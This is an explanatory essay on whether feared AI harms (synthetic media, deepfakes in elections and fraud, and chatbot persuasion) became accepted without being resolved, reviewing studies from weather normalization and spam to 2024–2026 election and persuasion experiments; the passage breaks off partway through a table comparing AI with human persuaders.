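# How Feared AI Harms Become Accepted Background When They Arrive Gradually

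## What does it mean for a feared harm to become accepted without being resolved?

Normalization is the process by which people stop being alarmed by something and come to treat it as ordinary. Often this does no damage, because the alarm was mistaken or somebody fixed the problem, and people were right to lose interest. In other cases, people lose interest while the harm continues. Newspaper coverage looks much the same in both cases, so the claim that society has "got used to" some harm of AI is easy to make but hard to check.

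Three AI harms worried researchers, journalists and governments before they were common. One was a flood of synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video wholly or largely produced by AI, which many expected to leave the public unable to tell what was real. Another was automated persuasion, the use of AI to change people's beliefs or choices through written messages or conversation. People feared that whoever controlled it could sway elections cheaply. The third was an internet full of bot traffic, meaning visits, requests and posts made by software rather than people. All three have since arrived gradually. The claim to test is that this gradual arrival led people to stop treating them as alarming while the harm continued.

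### Five outcomes and four measures

Testing whether a feared harm has become accepted without being resolved requires tracking four things over several years: how common it is, how much damage it does, how much attention it gets (press coverage, complaints, worry in surveys), and how strict the rules on it are. A single measurement of each can't show a trend, and different combinations of trends point to different outcomes.

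| Outcome | How common | Harm | Attention | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Rises | Never becomes large | Falls | Can loosen at little cost |
| Resolved | May stay high | Falls to a low level after a countermeasure or a change of habits | Usually falls | Usually stay, with other defences |
| Still alarming | High or rising | Persists | Stays high | Hold or tighten |
| Accepted without being resolved | High or rising | Persists | Falls, unless the rules loosen first | Loosen, unless attention falls first |
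| Not yet known | Any | Too little or too recent data | Any | Any |

A harm counts as accepted without being resolved, then, when it persists while attention falls or rules loosen. Either is enough.

Attention can fall in every row except "still alarming", so shrinking press coverage proves very little. Looser rules are ambiguous too, because a company may drop a rule after learning that it prevented nothing. The harm column separates the rows, but harm is the hardest of the four to measure, and people tend to use prevalence instead. A count of AI-written web pages shows how common such pages are, but not who was worse off because of them. Total harm can also grow while each encounter feels milder. If something becomes ten times as common and each instance does half the damage, the total damage is five times as large.

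A resolved harm can be hard to tell from a false alarm. If people put defences in place early, the damage may never appear, and the original warning will look like a false alarm. The practical difference shows only when somebody removes the defences.

### A worked example from the weather

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) tested how long an unusual temperature has to recur before people stop finding it remarkable. The AI cases need the same kind of test.

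The study used 2.18 billion geolocated tweets from the continental United States, posted from March 2014 to November 2016. Mongabay's *Study finds people quickly shrug off extreme weather as normal* (2019) reports that the tweets came from nearly 13 million users and that the list of weather words had about 250 entries, including "scorching" and "snowmageddon". For each county and week, the team compared the temperature with a reference period, 1981 to 1990, and counted the tweets about weather. Some counties had already had several warm years before a given week, while the same warmth was new to others, so the team could separate the effect of the temperature from the effect of familiarity with it.

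People talked about extreme temperatures when they were new, but less and less as they recurred. In *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures*, Moore told Popular Science that the effect begins to decline after two years of the same anomaly and disappears after eight. People's idea of normal weather therefore seems to come from roughly the last two to eight years. The team then applied this moving baseline to climate projections. Temperatures rise a great deal over the 21st century, but the gap between each year's weather and what people would by then consider normal stays close to zero.

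People might have lost interest because the heat had stopped bothering them. To find out, the team scored the mood of tweets that had nothing to do with the weather. Mood still dropped in unusually hot or cold spells, even after five to ten years of them. As Moore put it in UC Davis' *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*, "extreme temperatures still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it."

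These two results support normalization over adaptation. If people had adapted by buying air conditioners, changing their working hours or growing physically used to the heat, a hot week would have troubled them less, and both the remarks and the bad mood would have faded. If they had only revised their idea of what is normal, the remarks would have faded but the bad mood would have stayed. Both explanations predict fewer tweets about the weather, so the evidence for normalization is that the bad mood persisted.

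The team measured mood from tweets on subjects other than the weather, which kept the measure of harm separate from the measure of attention. If they had scored only tweets about the weather, fewer complaints would have looked like less discomfort. A survey that asks people whether they worry about bots has the same problem if anyone treats the answers as a measure of how bots affect them.

The study has limits as a model. Yotam Ophir, a science communication researcher quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, pointed out that Twitter users tend to be young, highly educated and urban. Mood is also a narrow measure of harm. Deaths from heat could fall as air conditioning spreads, while people go on feeling irritable. The study also did not show that the decline in remarks changed anyone's opinion of climate change. Those opinions depend heavily on politics, as Popular Science notes, and someone can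 find a heatwave too ordinary to mention but still let it influence their vote. The study also lacks the fourth measure, because weather isn't governed by a set of written rules.

Moore and colleagues called their result a "boiling frog" effect, after the story that a frog will leap out of boiling water but stay in slowly warming water until it cooks. The story is false. According to Quartz's *Humans are "boiling frogs," slowly getting used to climate-change temperatures*, experiments have shown that a live frog tries to escape as the water warms, and that one thrown into boiling water can't jump out. People still use the phrase to describe a human habit, but it isn't evidence that the habit exists.

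### Email spam, which stayed common

Spam went differently. In January 2004 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, told an audience at the World Economic Forum, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." CBS News reported in *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006* that he had in mind schemes to make senders identify themselves, for instance by solving a puzzle that only a person could solve.

Measured by spam's share of email, the forecast failed badly. The filtering company MessageLabs put that share at 40% in 2003 and 73% in an average month of 2004, according to Pew Research Center's *Email users get more spam*. It reached 88% in 2009 and 89.1% in 2010, according to Dark Reading's *Rustock Most Prolific Botnet*. It then fell to 70.5%, perhaps because the FBI had disabled two botnets (networks of hijacked computers that send spam), as Scientific American's *Spam Hits Lowest Point Since 2008*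 suggests. The security company Kaspersky (2026) puts it at 44.99% for 2025. These companies monitor different streams of mail, so the rate of decline is approximate, but almost half of email is still spam more than twenty years after the forecast.

Very little spam reaches a reader who has a good filter. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) tested eleven filtering products on 97,781 spam messages over 16 days in May 2026. Eight of them caught between 99.898% and 99.988% of the spam without blocking any of the 1,177 legitimate messages. The best of the eight let through about 12 spam messages and the weakest about 100. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* gives a similar figure for Gmail, more than 99.9%, though this is the company's claim about its own product. If 45% of mail is spam and a filter stops 99.9% of it, then roughly 4,500 of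 every 10,000 messages are spam, and four or five of those arrive.

The protection depends on upkeep. In the same test, the open-source filter Rspamd caught only 68% of spam and wrongly blocked 3.3% of legitimate mail. Spammers keep sending it, so the problem stays resolved only as long as the filters keep working.

The full record in Pew Research Center's *Spam 2007* (2007) mostly counts against the idea that users simply gave up complaining about spam. The idea does have some support in the surveys. Pew's researchers wrote in 2005 that users were settling into a level of discomfort they could tolerate, which sounds much like normalization.

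| Share of US email or internet users | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed more spam in a personal account | – | 24% | 28% | 37% |
| Used email less because of spam | 25% | 29% | 22% | 19% |
| Had received pornographic spam | – | 71% | 63% | 52% |
| Trusted email less because of spam | 52% | 62% | 53% | 55% |
| Had received a request for financial details | – | – | 35% | 36% |

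The share of people who called spam a big problem fell from 25% to 18% between 2003 and 2007, even as more people noticed an increase in it. That decline alone could reflect resignation, but the harm also fell. Fewer people were cutting back on email, fewer were receiving the pornographic messages that had upset them most, and 71% now relied on filters from their provider or employer. In the weather data, complaint fell without a matching fall in harm.

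The bottom two rows of the table are exceptions to the improvement, and two decades later they still are. Phishing, in which a message tricks the reader into handing over passwords or financial details, did not decline with the rest. SecurityWeek reports that nearly a fifth of the 1,008,597 complaints the FBI received in 2025 concerned phishing or spoofing. The FBI also counted $3 billion in losses that year from business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to divert a payment. Răileanu and Luca describe why filters struggle with such messages. One lure in their test was sent inside a genuine notification from Jira, a widely used work-tracking service, and another came from what was probably a hijacked business account, so both passed the sender checks.

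Bulk email spam is largely resolved for people with good filters, but targeted deception by email is not. AI harms also need to be assessed separately, since a term like "synthetic content" or "bot traffic" may cover both a harm that faded and one that persists.

### Where the ideas come from

The idea of a shifting baseline, in which people judge the present against recent experience and so miss slow change, comes from fisheries science. In a short 1995 essay, the marine biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as the natural state and measures decline from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as natural, so a very large loss can go uncounted even if nobody is careless. Pauly's version takes a working lifetime, but Moore and colleagues found something similar within a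 few years in the same population of adults, which is closer to the speed at which AI has changed.

Sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger popularised the phrase "normalization of deviance", which describes an organisation gradually accepting breaches of its own safety standards because none has yet ended badly. The idea applies where there is a written standard to depart from, so it bears on the fourth measure, the strictness of rules, and on whether anyone follows them. It is less useful for understanding the general public, which never set a written limit on how many bots it would tolerate.

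Attention itself was the subject of the economist Anthony Downs. Public concern about most domestic problems, Downs (1972) argued in *Up and down with ecology*, follows an "issue-attention cycle" that has little to do with whether the problem is getting better or worse. It has five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage the condition is already bad, often at its worst, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed.
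2. Alarmed discovery follows, often after some dramatic event, together with great confidence that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People then realise what a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them. Downs's example was smog, which came from cars that people wanted to keep.
4. Interest declines, as some people grow discouraged, others feel threatened and push the subject away, and others get bored.
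5. In the post-problem stage the issue sits in a kind of limbo, with occasional revivals.

Downs thought the cycle was most likely for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are no longer exciting to watch. Later critics have complained that the cycle has too many stages and that Downs neglected the ways attention can last.

In the last stage, a harm can drop out of the news and still be partly controlled, because the institutions and programmes that people set up during the alarm usually outlive it and go on doing some good. Spam filters, for example, still limit spam long after the alarm about it faded.

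Downs also offers an explanation that competes with gradual arrival, because the cycle does not require a problem to develop slowly. One of the examples was the American riots of 1965 to 1967, which were sudden and violent but still lost the public's attention once the television pictures stopped. If alarm about AI has faded, boredom and the sacrifices needed to act might explain it without any shifting baseline. Crediting gradualness would require evidence that abrupt harms kept people's attention longer than comparable gradual ones.

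## How much synthetic content is there, and has it done the damage that was feared?

Researchers have counted synthetic content more thoroughly than the other two feared harms. Their counts are good evidence of how common it is, but much weaker evidence of how much damage it does.

### What people expected

Warnings date from late 2017, when the first deepfakes appeared online. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. In 2018 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron warned in *Deep Fakes* that someone could tip an election by releasing a forged video too late for the victim to debunk it. They also expected people caught on genuine recordings to start claiming the recordings were fake, and called the benefit to these people the "liar's dividend".

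In 2022 Europol, the European police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Elections then became the main worry. In Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy* (2023), Nancy Gibbs, director of Harvard's Shorenstein Center, predicted that history would remember 2024 as "the first AI election". *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a 2023 warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was making it worse.

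These forecasts combine claims about how much synthetic content there will be, how it will affect votes, and whether people will still be able to tell what is real. The first claim could come true without the other two.

### One web page in ten, half of new articles

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web, taken between January 2021 and July 2026 by the nonprofit archive Common Crawl. In the latest snapshot, a detector called Open Pangram found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of pages. Many of the other pages are too old for a chatbot to have written them, and among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

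Most of the growth came from commercial sites. The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages before ChatGPT and 9.4% in early 2026. The figure for .org pages was 4.6%, while .edu and .gov pages stayed at around 1%.

The detector scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and the team counted every page that scored 0.2 or more, so the 10% includes human writing polished with AI. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, and nearly all of those must be mistakes, so the true figure for July 2026 may be closer to 9%. Pew Research Center ran 62,370 of the pages through a commercial detector from the same company, and the two agreed on 96% of them. But most pages are human-written, so two detectors that rarely flag anything would agree on about 90% by chance. Such tools can track a trend across thousands of pages but are unreliable on a single page. The 35% figure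 is also limited because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random sample. A separate study by Dolezal and colleagues, which used the Internet Archive, arrived at the same figure for newly published websites.

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, looked only at articles and found a higher share. It sampled 55,400 English articles and listicles published from January 2020 to March 2026. AI was the main author of 36% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years. The share has stayed close to 50% since early 2025.

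Graphite averaged the results of three detectors, each of which wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT. The firm also had three recent models write 2,000 articles each, and the detectors missed between 0% and 4.9% of them, depending on the detector and the model. Graphite did not test the detectors on AI drafts that a person had rewritten, so its estimate of the share of AI-written articles may be too low.

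The three percentages are compatible because one covers the whole web, another covers pages dated since late 2022, and the third covers new articles, which companies publish in bulk to attract search traffic. None is near Europol's 90%, and the AI-generated share of new articles has stopped rising. Graphite suspects that publishers found AI-generated articles do badly in search. In a separate study, the firm found that these articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT, though it did not measure how many people read them.

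Low-quality synthetic content produced in bulk is now called "slop", which Merriam-Webster made its word of the year for 2025. The percentages above don't measure slop, because detectors estimate whether AI wrote a page, not whether the page is any good. A careful article that someone tidied up with a chatbot can count the same as a page of filler.

### Music and short video

The data over time are cleaner for music because the French streaming service Deezer has scanned its uploads since January 2025. The figures below come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

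| Month | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of new uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | – |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |

Deezer's software looks for traces that music generators leave in the audio, usually too faint for people to hear. Deezer, which also sells the software, says it misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. These rates may not hold for a new generator whose output the software has never processed.

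People listen to very little of this music. Fully AI-generated tracks made up about 0.5% of streams on Deezer in November 2025 and between 1% and 3% by mid-2026. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Fraudsters upload tracks and fake plays to collect royalties. If the 85% figure still holds, genuine listening to AI music accounts for less than half a percent of all streams on Deezer.

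Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists and doesn't pay royalties on fraudulent streams, so the low figure partly reflects these measures. Listeners' tastes may also contribute. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a report by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell between May and November, and adds that listening has not had a sustained rise to match the supply.

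Other services may be letting more AI music through. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. In the accompanying survey of eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists had none. The two groups are different people, and a single track was enough to count, but the gap suggests that many listeners don't notice. In the previous year's survey, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one.

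Short video is harder to count. In late 2025 the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and classified the first 500 short videos it was shown. Kapwing's staff judged by eye that about a fifth were AI-generated. Their error rate is unknown, and a single account can't represent everyone's feed. Kapwing's count also measures what a platform recommended to a viewer, while Deezer's figures measure what people uploaded. By that comparison, AI video was reaching viewers far more easily than AI music.

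### The elections of 2024

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested the election forecasts in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined all 78 entries in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the year's elections around the world. They judged whether anyone had meant to deceive in each case and, for the deceptive ones, estimated what similar content would have cost to make without AI.

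They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Most often, these involved campaigns improving their own materials. A candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. The 39 also included parody and wrong answers from chatbots, so not all of them were harmless.

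Each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to reproduce with a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. In the best-known case, a robocall before the New Hampshire primary used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote. It reached up to 20,000 voters, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. The message was a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million, and rules against such calls had existed for years.

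Deceivers mostly used cheap fakes, which are misleading media made without AI, by editing, cropping or false captions. One cut the word "not" out of a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a News Literacy Project count that found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. An Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one.

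The WIRED database was far from complete. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) collected 231 deepfakes about the US election alone, posted between May and December 2024. The number of deepfakes and the likes and comments on them jumped shortly before major campaign events. This doesn't show that any of them changed a vote, but it does mean 78 is a poor guide to how many there were. The cost estimates are also incomplete, because a few hundred dollars is little to spend on one fake but adds up for someone who wants thousands.

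Simon and Altay reached a similar conclusion from a wider review of research, which covered the 2023 and 2024 elections. For the fear to come true, they argue, AI has to produce more misinformation than reliable information, people have to see it, and it has to persuade them. They accept the first step for the sake of argument and dispute the other two. Voters already have more messages than they can take in, and most rely on a few familiar sources for news. Even professional campaigns struggle to change minds. Simon and Altay cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections, which found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate.

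Tech Policy Press reports that the Alan Turing Institute also found no significant evidence that AI had altered results. These findings rule out a catastrophe more firmly than they rule out small effects, since a fake that shifted a few thousand votes in a close race could easily escape notice. Kapoor, Narayanan, Simon and Altay had all argued before 2024 that the fears were exaggerated. Being right counts in their favour, but having made the forecast also gives them a reason to read ambiguous cases as confirming it. Still, nobody has found anything like the armageddon that was forecast.

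### The midterms of 2026

In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) agreed that the worst had not happened but warned that this "should not be mistaken for stability". Political use of AI then grew very quickly.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists that tracks US campaign advertising, had found 33 AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads by May 2026. By September it had found 164, with just under $80 million behind them, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80% of those ads, and the Democratic side 11%. The October count was 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). That is still a small part of American campaign spending, which passed $15 billion in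 the 2024 cycle.

Sponsors also became less likely to say they had used AI. In May, 48% of the ads carried a disclaimer, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. By September, only 31% did. The real share is probably lower, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers and were more likely to miss ads without one. No federal law requires a disclaimer.

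Much of this was open mockery. In January, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, who was running for the US Senate, posted a video showing his Republican rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Nobody was likely to mistake it for real footage. Other ads were less obviously fake. PolitiFact, a fact-checking outlet, describes several by Citizens for Sanity in which a lifelike James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the same seat, says things he never said, such as "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist." Kapoor and Narayanan's method would have trouble classifying these ads because they contain both parody, which it counts as harmless, and invented statements by a candidate, which it counts as deceptive.

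PolitiFact notes that both parties used AI in ads during the Texas primaries. Politicians were already using AI images in 2024. Trump posted fake images of Taylor Swift and her fans supporting him, and Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, won Indonesia's presidency with the help of a cuddly AI-generated cartoon of himself. The Swift images were reported as a misinformation scandal, but by 2026 campaigns were budgeting for this kind of content.

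In September, Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, found it unclear whether AI-generated ads would turn out voters. Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, described their electoral impact as "yet to be seen". Kalla and Broockman's average effect of zero is a reason to expect little from AI ads used in the same way as ordinary ones. It is weaker evidence about whether such ads make voters doubt genuine footage.

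### Fraud, war footage and doubts about real evidence

The clearest damage from deepfakes has happened outside elections. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Kapoor and Narayanan found four financial scams among their 78 cases and set them aside as a different problem, along with non-consensual sexual images. They noted that better video could make a scam more convincing but doubted it would help political misinformation much. A fraudster needs to fool only one person with access to money, who has no prior wish to believe the lie. But one large theft can't show whether losses are rising, and totals for impersonation fraud, such as the FBI's figure for business email compromise, cover far more than deepfakes.

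BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, reported that the three most-viewed fake videos it found from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran had drawn more than 100 million views in total. AI-made clips of missile strikes were common during the conflict. Propagandists had earlier passed off video game footage as real, and view counts don't show how many people believed the videos. But people watching a distant war have few ways to check what they see, and they want pictures before reporters have any.

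The liar's dividend doesn't require anyone to make a fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent a crowd at an airport rally. Thousands of people had been there and journalists had taken their own photographs, but the public had also spent months hearing warnings about AI deception (Atlantic Council, 2024). Those warnings may have made the claim easier to believe, in which case they caused some of the damage.

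Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend*, a set of five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. People saw reports of real scandals involving politicians, and some then saw the politician dismiss the report as misinformation. Denying a written report won back some support and worked better than an apology or silence. Denying a scandal people had seen on video mostly failed, so people still trusted video enough to resist the lie. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was cheap and common, and that resistance may since have weakened. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, found experts worried about this.

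The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots reliably pushed back on election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

### Does distribution still limit the damage?

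The sceptics' main argument is that misinformation is limited by demand rather than supply. AI makes false stories easier to produce, but anyone could already write a lie or put a false caption on an old photo. Getting people to see it is harder, and AI doesn't give them more time to read. The people who do see it mostly went looking for it because they already agreed with it, and they don't much care about quality. If they already have all the misinformation they want, an extra million fakes will compete for the same few readers.

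Much of the evidence since 2024 suggests that the supply of synthetic content has risen enormously but people pay little more attention to it. AI writes half of new articles, but these rarely appear in search results. It also makes about half of new music on Deezer, but hardly anyone listens to it.

But some of that is due to gatekeepers. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer has excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations. Email filters do the same with spam. Distribution therefore limits the damage only where someone controls it and wants to keep synthetic content out. YouTube's short-video feed also distributes content, but if Kapwing's test is typical, it was showing new users AI video they had not asked for.

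People with money or patience can also get around the bottleneck. Campaigns bought airtime for their AI ads. Iranian operatives took a slower route, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. As Ahmed describes, they used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles in their names, then placed almost 100 of the articles in small and medium-sized news outlets. Simon and Altay had argued that AI can do little to make a source seem more trustworthy. The Iranian operatives relied instead on the trust readers already had in real publications, though getting articles into small outlets doesn't mean they changed anyone's mind.

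The demand half of the argument has held up better as an explanation of partisan misinformation. It was never meant to cover fraud, where the victim doesn't want the false message, or the liar's dividend, where there may be no false video.

### An outcome for each fear

The outcomes below use the categories from the first section.

| Feared effect | Outcome by late 2026 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
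| AI text crowds out human writing | False alarm so far | Evidence that many people read the AI articles, or search engines that start to favour them |
| AI music takes listeners and royalties from artists | Resolved on Deezer, not yet known elsewhere | Generators that evade the detector, or fraud figures from larger services |
| Slop fills short-video feeds | Common, but harm not yet known | Studies of what it displaces or does to viewers |
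| Deepfakes decide the elections of 2024 | False alarm | Proof of an effect in a close race |
| AI ads sway the midterms of 2026 | Not yet known | Comparisons of similar voters who did and didn't see them |
| Deepfakes make fraud worse | Real harm, but trend not yet known | Annual losses that separate deepfakes from other impersonation |
| Fake footage misleads people about wars | Not yet known | Measures of what viewers believed |
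| People dismiss true evidence as fake | Works for written reports, not yet known for current video | A repeat of the video experiments |

Politicians' open use of AI images is the closest example here of a harm that people have accepted without resolving. Spending on AI ads went from almost nothing in the 2024 cycle to well over $100 million in 2026, and the share of ads with a disclaimer fell as the number of ads grew. There is no proof that the ads have done harm. They may only replace the unflattering photographs and ominous voiceovers of older attack ads, in which case people have got used to a new style of campaigning and lost little. But if they teach voters to distrust real footage, the harm will appear later, when a politician denies a genuine recording and enough people believe the denial.

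## Can AI persuade people at scale, and is it being used to?

Unlike an AI-generated political ad, which shows everyone the same message, a chatbot can argue with each person separately, answer their objections and continue for as long as they reply. People feared this kind of automated persuasion separately from deepfakes, and the evidence that it works has become much stronger since 2024.

### The fear of cheap, tailored argument

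In October 2021, a year before ChatGPT, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown invited 30 experts to a workshop on what language models might do for propagandists. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, which built on that workshop, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) judged with high confidence that the models would be useful for influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Propaganda would cost less to write, so more groups would try it, and firms that sold it as a service might gain an edge. Operators who knew little of their target's language or culture would write more convincingly. Investigators often caught campaigns by spotting the same text posted by many accounts, but a model could word every post differently. It could also chat with each target one on one.

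Goldstein and colleagues called the exercise speculative and pointed out that a propagandist needs a way to distribute the text and an audience that will believe it.

In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). The Nation (2024) published a forecast that AI phone callers would play a big part in that year's US election, and raised the concern that a rich candidate with no real following could buy large numbers of them.

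### Facts mattered more than tailoring

In mid-2025 the evidence was still mixed. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found in three experiments with 4,829 people that reading an AI-written message shifted views even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

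A much larger study then found a clear advantage for conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model trying to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The team compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

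The most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted opinion by 11.8 percentage points. Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the advantage was 52% for GPT-4.5. These gaps are only about three percentage points and could easily be missed in a smaller study. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

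Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, made little difference. Models that had information about the participant, such as their existing views and the reasons for them, were more persuasive by an average of 0.43 points. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked better. The average effect was then 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive.

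The fear that persuasion would become cheap held up better. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently afterwards. The team also built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade a person most. Using it to choose replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9. That matched an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group doesn't need a leading AI company's cooperation to run a persuasive chatbot.

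The gains in persuasiveness came with a loss of accuracy. An automated checker, which the team had tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of 466,769 factual claims accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate.

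The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model that the team told to make things up was no more convincing than one told to use facts. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing claims runs short of true ones. Better fact-checking would not remove the problem. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

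### Voters, petitions and champion debaters

Before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans complete three rounds of conversation with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support moved by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale and that about a third of the shift remained a month later. They put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

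Fewer people changed how they planned to vote. The share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a pro-Harris conversation, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a pro-Trump one. The gains were larger before Canada's 2025 election, at 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. Poilievre's gain fell to 2.5 points when the chatbot was told to avoid facts and evidence. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they already knew so much about Trump and Harris.

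Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare by entering their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and won signatures mainly from people who had. Campaigns could therefore treat mobilising sympathisers and converting opponents as separate uses of the technology.

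None of this showed whether AI was more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI beat them, and 43 later returned for coaching that included practice against it.

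| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
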